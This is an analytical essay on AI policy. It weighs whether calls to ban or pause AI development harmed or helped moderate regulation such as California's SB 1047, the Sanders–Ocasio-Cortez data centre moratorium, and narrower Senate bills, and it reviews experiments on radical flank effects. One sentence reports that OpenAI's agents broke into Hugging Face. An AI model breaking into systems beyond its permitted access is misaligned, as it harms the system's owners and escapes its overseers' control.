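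Ball was right that effective altruists and people close to them influenced Wiener. Wiener told Lawfare that people he respected and trusted in San Francisco had drawn him to the subject, and Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that his former girlfriend had once explained AI risk to the senator. This influence explains Wiener's interest in catastrophic risk but doesn't show what he wanted to do about it. People who share that concern disagree about whether to stop AI development.

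Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks had described. Roytburg added that the hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs on Weiss-Blatt's map used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate. This undermines the inference from a map of funding to a common plan, but it is only a partial reply because groups can want the same thing without coordinating.

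Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits. Any funder under attack would say something similar, so remarks to its own community are better evidence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an Open Philanthropy staff member who posts as lukeprog listed what he regarded as concrete progress on the worst risks: government AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies, a draft European code of practice, export controls on chips, and some technical research. None of these stops American companies from building frontier models. He gave most of the credit to people who had worked for years behind the scenes, and little to public campaigns.

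Weiss-Blatt had reason not to rely on what groups in the movement said about themselves. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects posts in which members discussed hiding their main concern from newcomers. In 2011 an influential member told a high-school student that a careers group was right to "talk about 'lives saved' with their public face" and to let committed members hear about existential risk. Others, including Astral Codex Ten's author, expressed similar views in later years.

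But the posts are about recruiting people through charity for the poor, and the members kept quiet about their fear of extinction, which the Center for AI Safety announced to the world's press in 2023. Neither of Weiss-Blatt's articles quotes anyone at the center describing SB 1047 as a way to halt AI.

### What the sponsors and supporters had asked for

To support its account of the Center for AI Safety, Reason quoted the one-sentence statement that the center organized in 2023: "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories did not ask for a pause. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails and new institutions. The center later wrote in its newsletter that its statement was meant to establish agreement about the risk, whereas the Future of Life Institute had called for a specific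 policy.

Other proposals from the center give opponents a better case. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the center had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold and low enough to cover Llama 2. Ball called the proposal strict regulation that amounted to a ban. Hendrycks had also suggested a "CERN for AI", modeled in name on the European physics laboratory, a multinational laboratory that would take most of the world's advanced chips and sideline the big commercial laboratories. Both ideas would allow frontier development to continue in some form, but they show that a sponsor of SB 1047 had wanted much more than the bill contained.

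| Person or group | Part in SB 1047 | Position on stopping or slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Sponsor, through its Action Fund | Warned of extinction without asking for a pause; proposed strict limits on open models |
| Encode Justice | Sponsor | Joined the Future of Life Institute's call for licensing |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Wanted public computing power |
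| Scott Wiener | Author | Said in 2024 that innovation and safety were complementary; asked companies in 2026 to pace development |
| Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Supporters | Signed the 2023 pause letter |
| Elon Musk | Supporter | Signed the 2023 pause letter, but was building frontier AI at xAI when he backed the bill |

The clearest overlap with ban advocacy is among the bill's supporters. Bengio and Russell, who had signed the pause letter, later urged California to pass SB 1047. So did Musk, another signatory, who was by then running a frontier AI company (Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). His signature on the pause letter was evidently a poor guide to what he would do. The Center for AI Policy, which Weiss-Blatt quoted as wanting strict licensing and a clampdown on open models, also backed the bill in *Governor Newsom Must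 Support SB 1047*.

Many other supporters earned their living from AI. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement in which workers at leading AI companies called it "feasible and appropriate" for those companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms. The start-ups Notion and Imbue also supported the bill, as did one of the country's largest labor unions.

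Ball's deeper complaint was about control, and he summed up most of the movement's advice as a demand to "put us in charge of AI development and AI chips". The Dossier has similarly accused most doomers of wanting to capture the technology for their own circle, and has said the strictest of them would settle for this if they could not get a halt. But people who want to control AI development usually want it to continue, so their desire for control is weak evidence that they plan to ban it.

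Ball did not think the movement as a whole opposed AI. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Ball called the movement "a long-term friend" of people who want technology to transform the world for the better, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He warned that it could become the anti-AI movement its opponents described if it joined forces with unions and campaigners against misinformation.

### Hendrycks's company and the opponents' investments

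Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and launched publicly in mid-July 2024. Within days, Pirate Wires (2024), the news site that later ran Ball's article, reported that this could be a significant conflict of interest because Hendrycks might profit from testing and audit rules that his organization had helped write.

Hendrycks replied that the bill's auditors would work like an accounting firm, checking whether a company had done what it claimed, not whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need test data, and that Gray Swan's software could supply it. That was a reasonable point, and the public had good reason to know about the company. Hendrycks soon announced that he would give up his stake in Gray Swan, which Astral Codex Ten valued at about $20 million.

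Even if Hendrycks had kept his shares in Gray Swan, they would not have given him a reason to want a ban. The company sells to organizations that build or use AI, and the market Pirate Wires described would exist only if developers kept training large models. The conflict of interest was a reason to look closely at the bill's audit and testing clauses, and perhaps to ask someone else to write them.

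The two sides also disagreed about how much of the bill Hendrycks's group had written. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at its Action Fund, said it had given technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on everything in the bill. Wiener had already announced that he intended to legislate when he asked the sponsors for help. According to The Nation, AI developers also contributed extensively. Calvin had an interest in playing down his group's role, but several groups evidently contributed to the text.

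Opponents of SB 1047 had financial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, perhaps its loudest opponent, invests heavily in AI companies. Reason quoted the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li's warning that the bill would cripple academic research, but did not mention that she had founded an AI start-up. Astral Codex Ten cites a report that the company was worth a billion dollars, that Andreessen Horowitz had backed it, and that neither Li, in her article against the bill, nor the members of Congress who relied on it had disclosed this. If Gray Swan is a reason to dismiss the bill, Li's company is also a reason to dismiss her warning. It is fairer to disclose both interests and judge what Hendrycks and Li argued.

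### Whether aims predict how a law will grow

The bill's supporters sometimes described it as a beginning. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it an "important and reasonable first step" toward developing frontier AI responsibly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice called it "a critical step" in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Hendrycks had speculated that American regulation might help lead to international standards that China would also accept.

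In an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within effective altruism, Calvin said many opponents did not think the bill itself was extreme but feared it was "the first step to shutting down AI development". He acknowledged that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as licensing, strict liability or government testing of models, but pointed out that the bill contained none of them. Opponents were therefore right to expect requests for more regulation. Whether the bill would have made those requests easier to grant depends on the powers it created.

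Some of the bill's terms could have become stricter without a new law. From 2027 a state agency, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models, could have changed the amount of computing power that brought a model under the bill. It could also have set detailed audit rules and issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risk. Courts would have decided over time what counted as reasonable care. But the agency could not have removed the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million, so lowering the compute threshold would not have extended the rules to cheaper models. A license requirement or a ban on training would have needed another vote in both houses and the governor's signature.

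Open models were the most exposed to these powers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop other people from removing the safeguards, and Calvin conceded that such a developer might find it harder to meet the duty of reasonable care. Ball expected the state's guidance to include precautions that open developers could not take. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition of opponents described the bill as a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI" near the frontier, but acknowledged that it would not ban any existing open model. This objection was serious regardless of who had funded the bill's sponsors.

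The bill became weaker during 2024. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had added the $100 million minimum partly because of worries about start-ups, and had dropped a requirement for developers to submit documents under penalty of perjury. Wiener also gave up a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had questioned whether California could run it well, and the state needed to save money. The sponsors accepted these changes. This shows that industry could get the rules weakened, though not what the sponsors would have asked for after the bill became law.

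Opponents can also point to what Senator Scott Wiener did two years later. In September 2026, his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* announced that he and the legislators behind AI safety laws in New York and Illinois wanted companies to agree to "pace the development of increasingly powerful models" until safety research caught up, with outside experts verifying the agreement. This proposal comes much closer to calling for a ban than anything in SB 1047 did, and anyone who had predicted that Wiener would eventually ask for slower development was right.

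But the lawmakers made their request after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and as OpenAI released its first model at its "critical" level of cyber capability. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace that same month. The request therefore looks at least as much like a response to these events as the next stage of an old plan. The lawmakers also asked the companies to reach a voluntary agreement and did not propose using their state laws to impose one.

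### When a bill's origin is fair evidence

Support for SB 1047 is weak evidence that someone wants a ban, because many people who did not want one also supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten reports that 62 percent of Californians supported it in a poll that both sides helped to word. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten groups working on AI policy wants a ban, that nine in ten of those would support the bill, and that 62 percent of the other groups would too. Learning that a group backed the bill would then raise the chance that it wants a ban from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

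Helping to draft the bill is better evidence of a person's views than supporting it, since few people would do that work unless they took the risks seriously. But people who want a pause and people who want only safety tests both take the risks seriously. A public call for a halt, or a private message describing the bill as a route to one, would be much stronger evidence that someone wants to stop AI.

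A bill's origin matters most where its text leaves a gap that the sponsors might later help to fill. SB 1047, for example, left "reasonable care" to be clarified in guidance from state officials, who might well have asked the Center for AI Safety for advice. A legislator who valued open models therefore had good reason to ask what the center thought of them, and the center's proposed limit of 10^23 operations was a legitimate cause for concern. A sponsor's financial interests and any public statements about what it wants next are legitimate concerns for the same reason.

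Citing a bill's origin is guilt by association when the bill's text already answers the question, or when a shared donor is its only link to a ban. Anyone could read SB 1047 to see whether a developer needed permission to train a model, and Moskovitz's grants had no bearing on the answer. One way to test an objection is to imagine the same clause coming from a sponsor with no ties to effective altruism. Ball's warning about open models would still deserve an answer, but the link Reason drew between the bill and a pause would have no basis, because it rests entirely on the movement's donors and beliefs.

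## The case that ban advocacy harms moderate regulation

Some supporters of AI regulation think that campaigners for a ban are making their work harder. Even if these supporters don't believe that a bill like SB 1047 was a step toward a halt, they worry that legislators might believe it or find it convenient to say so.

*Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made an early version of this argument by drawing a lesson from opponents of new housing. They usually ask for affordable homes or protection of the countryside rather than opposing houses outright, and if developers can't meet those demands, nothing gets built. Clare advised people who wanted a pause to ask instead for audits, public risk reports and proof of safety before release. He thought such rules would be easier for politicians to accept and closer to what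 most people worried about AI want, which is safe progress.

Opponents of SB 1047 suspected that its supporters wanted a halt and were asking for modest rules as a way to get one. Clare's housing campaigners use roughly that tactic. Clare himself wanted AI development to continue, and his rules would let a company release a model once it had proved the model safe. But he also wrote that the requirements might be hard to meet, so an opponent could cite his post as evidence that such rules are a ban in disguise.

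Anton Leicht's spring 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue* is the fullest statement of this view. Leicht works on international AI policy and addresses readers who care mainly about catastrophic risk. He thinks they are lucky in how AI has developed so far, because shortages of computing power hold back progress, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He argues that a pause could restart the race on worse terms. He also argues that merely campaigning for a pause damages the politics of AI, which could be true even if he is wrong about the pause itself.

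### The data center moratorium

Leicht was responding to S. 4214, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the week before, on 25 March 2026, and announced jointly with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Sanders had first called for a moratorium on data center construction in December 2025, according to Axios' *Democrats target data centers in AI fight* (2025).

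The bill would stop the construction of AI data centers on the day it became law. Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing another law that kept unsafe AI products off the market, shared the economic gains with workers, and prevented data centers from raising utility bills or harming the environment. That law would also have to let local communities approve or refuse new data centers, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*. In the meantime, the United States would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable rules.

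*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", which makes it ban advocacy by its sponsors' own description. The pause is less direct than the ones PauseAI and Yudkowsky want, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, but it could last for years. Axios' *Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill* (2026) noted that Congress was far from passing any AI legislation, let alone a law the two sponsors would consider strong.

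In an interview the same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called a moratorium "idiocy" and said it would mean that "China is going to move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, wrote on X that "A moratorium is China First", according to Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal*. The Trump administration's interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said a moratorium would be akin to "a complete capitulation" to China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

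Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and a harsh critic of the AI industry, did not sign on to the bill, though Leicht reports that he expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns soon after it appeared. In January he had said that local voters should decide whether to permit data centers.

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, had introduced her own bill eight days earlier. The bill, announced in her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), would bar the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans, to launch nuclear weapons, or to fire autonomous weapons at people without human authorization. She said Congress was "behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI". She also said that the United States had to win the AI race against China, as MeriTalk reported. Her announcement came before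 the moratorium bill, so it can't count as a reaction to it.

The bill stalled in the Senate, where BillTrack50 still listed a single sponsor in May and no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) names nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

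### Material for opponents

The simplest way for ban advocates to hurt moderates is to say things that opponents can quote against anyone who worries about AI, and opponents do quote them. Andreessen linked to Yudkowsky's TIME article when he attacked regulation in 2023, and Reason tied SB 1047 to the campaign for a pause.

The moratorium bill gave opponents of AI regulation new material. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2026) accused the sponsors of choosing a moratorium first and then collecting fears to justify it. She offered their reasoning about AI safety as the clearest example. She also listed the belief that AI is an existential threat among "well-worn anxieties". A reader persuaded by her might listen less patiently to the next person who raises that threat, even in support of a much narrower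 rule.

But Omaar was criticizing an actual moratorium. Moderate regulation suffers only if someone uses the same material against a narrower bill and a legislator who would have supported that bill changes sides. Opponents of SB 1047 did use the material that way, but Leicht only forecasts that legislators would change sides.

Leaders of companies that build frontier models also supply some of the material. The bill's findings, summarized in *Section by Section* (2026), quote Elon Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Sanders's office added that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Sanders could have written much the same findings if PauseAI had never existed, so moderates would gain less than they might hope from persuading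 the pause groups to keep quiet.

### Condemning the ban

Leicht expects lawmakers who want to look balanced to attack the moratorium, because they will find "no cheaper signal" that they are not against growth or technology. Two Democrats, Warner and Fetterman, had already done so when he wrote. Steidler wrote in *Why Democrats Will Shun the Sanders Ocasio-Cortez Data Center Bill*, the day after the bill was introduced, that nearly all Democrats wanted "nothing to do with it".

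Five months later, Sanders was asking AI companies to pause development itself, a more radical request than a halt to construction. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Democrats who might run for president were avoiding the subject. One suggested explanation was that they were waiting for the results of November's midterm elections. If condemning a pause were as easy and useful as Leicht thought, they would have had little reason to wait.

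It is also unclear why such condemnation would hurt moderate regulation. The lawmaker in Leicht's example attacks the moratorium to show that "your own proposal is not anti-growth", so the moratorium makes it easier to win support for that proposal.

Neither Fetterman nor Warner used the moratorium as a reason to oppose rules in general. Fetterman wrote in his post that the country could put "appropriate guardrails" in place without letting China win. In the interview where he called the moratorium idiocy, Warner also objected to leaving decisions about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to the defense secretary alone, and said they should be matters of policy. Publicly opposing a ban may even make it less risky for a senator to back a safety bill, since an opponent will struggle to convince voters that he wants to shut AI down.

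Fetterman's later remarks give Leicht better support. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order for a data center moratorium in July, Fetterman called it a win for China. He responded the same way to Sanders's call for an AI pause in August. He then rejected "hyperbole over data centers or AI doomsdaying" in a statement quoted in *Sen. Fetterman Backs Pres. Trump's Stance on Data Centers* (2026).

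Fetterman objected to a policy in March, but by September he was objecting to a way of talking about AI. Someone who came to his office to explain why models need tests for catastrophic risks might sound to him like another doomsayer. If so, the moratorium proposal would have made him less willing to listen to moderates. But he was discussing data centers, and he did not withdraw what he had said about guardrails. His vote on a testing bill would be much better evidence than his choice of words.

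### Why many safety researchers keep away from PauseAI

Moderates also fear for their own reputations. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who both reject this caution, say they have heard it from AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. They describe someone who thinks stopping progress toward artificial general intelligence would be good but infeasible, and so asks for something smaller. This person expects that an extreme request would make officials take the smaller one less seriously, and so keeps quiet about the larger hope without lying.

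People who work on AI safety have given many other reasons for not endorsing PauseAI, most of them unrelated to moderate bills. Some think the group's limits are far too strict, and have pointed to a passage on its website under which training runs of perhaps one billion parameters, a size one programmer can manage, would need approval. Others believe that a pause by only the more careful companies, or only the United States, would let less cautious developers take the lead. Some don't think current models are dangerous enough to justify a pause, or think the group makes careless claims about AI's risks. A few admit that they are embarrassed to join a protest but not to write a policy report.

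Any of these reasons would keep a researcher from endorsing PauseAI even if the group had no effect on Congress, so its shortage of endorsements is weak evidence of whether it harms moderate regulation.

The political argument against asking for a pause is that it uses up goodwill with officials, and that opponents can later cite the request as proof that the person wants to give up America's technological lead or bomb data centers. Asking only for reporting and transparency is harder to attack. This is a plausible explanation of how an individual lobbyist loses access, but a less convincing one of how a bill fails, because opponents tied SB 1047 to a pause even though the Center for AI Safety had never called for one.

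Keeping quiet about wanting a ban is also risky. Weiss-Blatt effectively used old posts in which effective altruists discussed hiding their main concern from newcomers. If a group that publicly supports only incident reports turns out to have wanted a halt all along, its opponents will have something more damaging than an open letter, because they can call the group dishonest as well as extreme. Moderates who really do prefer moderate rules don't run this risk, and Leahy and Gabe's argument is aimed at those who privately want more.

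### The fringes of both parties

Leicht also warns that a pause will tie the whole subject to the political fringes. Support for drastic action on AI comes from the populist left and the populist right. Some of these people worry about extinction, and others about jobs, electricity bills or the power of technology companies. Most federal legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Leicht doubts that moderate senators will follow a policy that comes from Sanders and is endorsed by an associate of Steve Bannon. He points out that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest rates, failed.

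The moratorium's progress in Congress supports him. The bill attracted no Republican sponsor in either chamber, and even Hawley would not go as far as Sen. Bernie Sanders. Outside Washington, though, the idea quickly gained respectability. The environmental group Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people had mostly dismissed its October 2025 call for a national moratorium. By March 2026, dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering pauses on construction, with both Democrats and Republicans leading the efforts. When Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in February, Sanders said in a statement that people had seen his proposal as "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months earlier.

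Most of this support had little to do with superintelligence. Local officials were concerned about land, water and electricity prices, and a governor who stops construction for those reasons has not endorsed a pause in AI development. The data center moratorium may therefore be starting to look less fringe, while the idea of stopping frontier AI still looks fringe. If so, Leicht is right to tell safety advocates that their allies want something else, but the people he expected to look like radicals now include the governor of New York.

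The left and the populist right, the political camps of Sanders and Hawley, can also produce moderate proposals together. On 26 March, the day after Sanders introduced his bill, Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office announced in *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026) that she and Hawley were asking a federal agency to make data centers report their energy use every year. Warren is on the left of her party and Hawley is a populist conservative, so their joint request is an example of Leicht's horseshoe.

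### A radical flank with no moderates

Defenders of pause campaigns often reply that a radical demand makes a milder one look reasonable. This is the helpful version of the radical flank effect, and researchers have found it in experiments on other movements. Leicht accepts that it can happen but denies that it applies here, for two reasons.

The effect needs a moderate wing with the same broad goals but gentler methods, and Leicht finds none behind the Sanders bill. Warner and Fetterman rejected "the entire premise" rather than offering a softer pause, and Slotkin's bill seemed to Leicht to address different concerns.

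Leicht's description of the senators is only partly right. Warner and Fetterman rejected the moratorium, but both wanted some limits on AI. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, came closer to acting as the moderate wing that Leicht says is missing. In January, he responded to Sanders's original call by saying that he did not want a moratorium on data centers but that Sanders was right about the country "sleepwalking past risks".

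Some senators also proposed milder bills on data centers. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes a February bill that would make data centers supply their own power. A bill by Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, would let them stay on the grid if they paid for the extra capacity, according to E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*. These bills are moderate counterparts to the electricity part of Sanders's campaign. But voters were already angry about their electricity bills when he first called for a moratorium, so he may deserve no credit for these proposals. Neither proposal deals with catastrophic risk, where Leicht's claim holds up better.

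His other reason is that moderates who borrow from radicals could end up with a weakened pause, which he thinks would be worse than none. A climate activist, by contrast, can welcome almost any cut in emissions. If the United States stopped alone, chips, money and researchers would eventually move to another country, where American voters would have no say over them. Preventing that would require an enforceable treaty, which would take years to negotiate. Politicians heading into a presidential primary would want a quicker victory, so Leicht expects them to pass the domestic ban and put off the treaty. The export ban in Sanders's bill does not satisfy him, because supply chains can move and other countries can pool the chips they already have.

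*We're Not Ready*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on pauses and company safety policies, raises a similar worry. It would welcome some kinds of moratorium, but would consider a pause harmful if it relied on executive orders that the next president might cancel, was patchily enforced, and did not slow progress in hardware and algorithms. The post expresses little confidence in either judgment.

The danger Leicht describes would arise if a weak pause became law, which is a distant prospect for a bill with one Senate sponsor. Congress could also weaken the proposal by dropping the moratorium and keeping the House version's requirement that data centers report on their financing, water use and energy use. The result would be moderate regulation, but not the kind that someone worried about extinction wants. Leicht expects this loss, with moderates taking up jobs and prices and dropping catastrophic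 risk. That would make ban advocacy useless to safety advocates, which is a less serious criticism than saying it does harm.

### Narrower bills after March 2026

No moderate bill clearly lost a sponsor or a vote because of the moratorium. Slotkin's bill made progress. She later told reporters that she expected it to become part of the annual defense policy bill, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. That summer, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel had approved provisions on the subject. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that members of both parties proposed in July to write human control over AI weapons into federal law.

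These cases are a weak test. The Pentagon had spent February and March publicly fighting Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance, which gave Congress a separate reason to act. A limit on the military is also hard to mistake for a ban on AI. Opponents could more easily compare a bill requiring safety tests for frontier models to a pause.

Some harm might also go unrecorded, because a senator who decides not to introduce a testing bill because it would remind colleagues of Sanders will not announce that decision. In March Van Hollen was still looking for a Republican to join his electricity bill, and said that the Republicans he approached "sort of support the basic idea". Fear of being associated with a moratorium could explain their hesitation, but so could reluctance to help the other party.

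Leicht did not claim that the damage had already happened. His alternative to a pause starts with transparency rules, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, then adds independent assessment of AI companies, and leaves stricter measures until regulators know what is missing. Three years after the first open letter calling for a pause, he wrote that the first step was "going pretty well". He feared that a presidential primary would drag this work into a fight over whether to stop AI, but the candidates for 2028 had not yet taken sides.

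## The case that ban advocacy helps moderate regulation

Many campaigners for a pause disagree with Clare and Leicht and think that calls for a ban help moderate regulation. They argue that a public demand to stop AI makes a bill about safety tests look mild, and that people who fear extinction lose more trust by hiding the fear than by admitting it. These two claims rest on different evidence and have different implications for what moderates should do.

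Holly Elmore, an American campaigner, made the case for an indefinite worldwide pause in a 2023 debate among effective altruists. She based her view of social change on animal advocacy, where groups such as The Humane League play an "inside game" of negotiating with meat companies for better treatment of animals, while others play an "outside game" of protest and public pressure. More radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere may break into a farm at night to film conditions if nobody else draws attention to them. Elmore thought companies were more willing to make voluntary commitments when the alternative was worse for them. She saw plenty of people in AI safety playing the inside game and hardly any playing the outside game.

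Elmore expected calls for a pause to help narrower proposals too. They would shift the Overton window, the range of ideas people take seriously, and so make other safety measures "seem more moderate and less controversial". They would also make a world without artificial general intelligence the starting point of the argument, so that a company wanting to build it would have to show that it was safe, and a safety rule would no longer look like a loss. She thought the public was ready to listen. A YouGov poll taken the week after the 2023 open letter had found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, though Rethink Priorities got 51 percent when it repeated the poll.

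One of Elmore's arguments also helps her opponents. She wrote that people usually see slowing an industry down as a drawback of regulation, "But, here, that's the idea!" Her example was American environmental reviews, which take a federal agency 3.4 years on average, and she said that adding a few years to AI development would be "a godsend". Anyone who suspects that campaigners want paperwork to stall AI can quote her, just as they can quote PauseAI on liability. But she was describing her own hopes for regulation, and the people who drafted SB 1047 may not have shared them.

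### Contrast and guilt by association

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", uses it in *Radical Flank Effects* for the benefit or harm that radical groups bring to the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones. According to NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), he studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970 and concluded that radicals had helped the moderates.

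A radical group can help a moderate one through contrast. People compare the two, decide that the moderate group is reasonable, feel similar to its members, and support it more. The opposite process is assimilation, or guilt by association, in which dislike of the radical group spreads to the moderate one. Which process occurs depends largely on whether the audience sees the groups as separate.

A campaigner against fur farming gave an example of assimilation in a reply to Elmore. Acquaintances, most of them neutral or sympathetic, often began by objecting to "our" tactics of throwing paint on fur coats and letting animals out of their cages, though the campaigner's organization had never done either.

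Haines adds that outsiders decide who counts as radical by judging whether a group's aims, language and tactics are legitimate. A legislator who fears extinction from AI may regard SB 1047 as a weak compromise, while an investor who finds that fear absurd may regard it as extreme. Elmore's argument holds for the investor only if the investor can be persuaded that the bill differs from a ban.

### What the experiments found

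*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the first experiments on the effect. In one, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty to animals.

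The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used the same design but was about climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second group educated the public and lobbied governments.

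| Aims and tactics of the first group | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The effect was about the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Radical aims had no significant effect on support in either experiment.

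This is awkward for ban advocates, because they are radical mainly in what they ask for. PauseAI does not endorse or engage in disruptive civil disobedience, the Future of Life Institute collects signatures, and MIRI outlines treaties. The closest match in the table is a group with radical aims and moderate tactics. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when such a group was present, but the difference is too small to rule out chance. Simpson and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that outsiders learn more from what a group does than from its stated aims, which it may have polished for the public.

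The participants' other answers fit the idea of contrast. When the first climate group used radical tactics, people rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical (14.9 out of 100 instead of 19.1), and those who saw the moderate group as less radical tended to identify with it and support it more. There was also some evidence of assimilation, because the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative after the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about how much other people supported the moderate group. The design also favored contrast, because participants read about the moderate group right after the first group. If some time had passed, they might have remembered only that activists in this cause throw stones.

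Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, used invented newspaper articles and got less consistent results. In their British study, 485 people read about two groups protesting against a university's decision to offer less environmentally friendly food. Support for the peaceful main group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 out of 7 when the other group harassed and injured people, a gain of half a standard deviation. Participants also rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent, whereas a simple contrast effect would have made it seem less extreme.

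In their American study of 455 people, about a campaign against fracking, support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83 when a violent group appeared beside it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Support did rise among participants who sympathized with the environmental cause, but not among resistant participants. Moderates may therefore gain mostly among people already partly on their side, though the study could not firmly establish a difference between the two audiences. The articles also told participants that the movement had split over tactics, so they knew from the start that they were judging two groups.

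The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Britain, where the climate protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protest. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater identification with and support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organization. The study involved real organizations and news coverage, but people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest. Someone who began to follow climate news that fortnight might have warmed to Friends of the Earth anyway. Just Stop Oil also stood out for blocking a motorway, which PauseAI does not do.

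Studies of how protest affects the cause itself disagree. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found in three experiments that extreme tactics, a category that included inflammatory rhetoric, reduced support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protesters lost support for their own group but made people more concerned about climate change. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports preliminary results from a British test that used 100 real news articles. A protest can make the protesters unpopular, help a milder group and still do little for the policy both groups want, so a study's result depends partly on which of these it measures.

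There seems to be no published experiment that shows people a campaign to ban frontier AI and then measures their support for a group that wants safety tests. The nearest is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a survey experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They concluded that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, but did not compare a radical group with a moderate one. Elmore thought in 2023 that politicization was the biggest risk of public advocacy. She imagined Donald Trump adopting the words "Pause AI" and making them useless to everyone else overnight.

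### How the doomer charge undermines contrast

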